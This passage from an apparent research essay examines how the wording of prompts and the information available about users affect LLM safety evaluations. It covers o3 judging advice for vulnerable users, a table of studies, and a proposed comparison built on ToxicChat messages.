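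GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, and another language model, o3, rated the answers for safety on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated each answer once for a generic user and again for particular users in circumstances that health or finance professionals had described. For highly vulnerable users, the ratings fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable users, they rose slightly.

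o3 rated the same answers to the same questions, and only its information about the user changed, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the fall. The models being rated had not received that information, so they could have done better only by asking for it or by giving everyone more cautious advice.

Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the user to each prompt, choosing either those that regular users of language models said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. The two groups largely agreed, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. With the extra facts, ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than the ratings o3 gave when it had no information about the user beyond the prompt.

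No experts checked o3's ratings, and people may not mention what they say they would. If the result holds, though, realistic prompts alone won't make a safety test of personal advice realistic, because the judge also needs information the user didn't mention. This matters less for requests for something like malware, which is dangerous whoever receives it.

### The missing comparison

Direct comparisons of author-written and independently written prompts for the same harms appear to be rare, and none of these studies makes one for harmful requests. The table lists the studies roughly from the most human wording to the least:

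| Study | Whose words the models received | Test authors' wording of the same cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot users | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Chatbot users | No |
| Stamatis and colleagues, audit | Chatbot users | No |
| Bean and colleagues | Participants describing invented cases | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | Forum users (38%) and language models (62%) | No |
| Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly forum users, with artificial changes | No |
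| Kempermann and colleagues | A language model working from forum posts | No |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | A language model imitating patients | Yes |

The two studies with both kinds of wording are medical. In one, models did 18 to 32 points worse when people chose what to say. In the other, they did about equally well when a language model restated every fact in a patient's voice. This suggests that missing information hurts performance more than style does. But the studies used models from different years, and the messages written by a language model may have lacked whatever makes real ones difficult.

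Researchers could make the missing comparison by starting from harmful messages that users have already sent. Raters would write a neutral description of what each user wanted, and benchmark authors who hadn't seen the message would write a prompt from the description. The same models would then answer both versions. Asking outsiders to word invented requests would be easier, but those writers would be playing a part, as the participants in the Oxford study were, whereas the original users would have wanted an answer.

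ToxicChat contains roughly 540 toxic messages that are not jailbreaks, enough for a first attempt. However, it dates from 2023 and at least one model, LLM360 K2, was trained on it, so newer conversations would be better. The descriptions would also have to include everything the user had said and nothing more. Otherwise the benchmark authors' prompts would contain different information from the originals, and the comparison would have the same weakness as the one between written cases and conversations.
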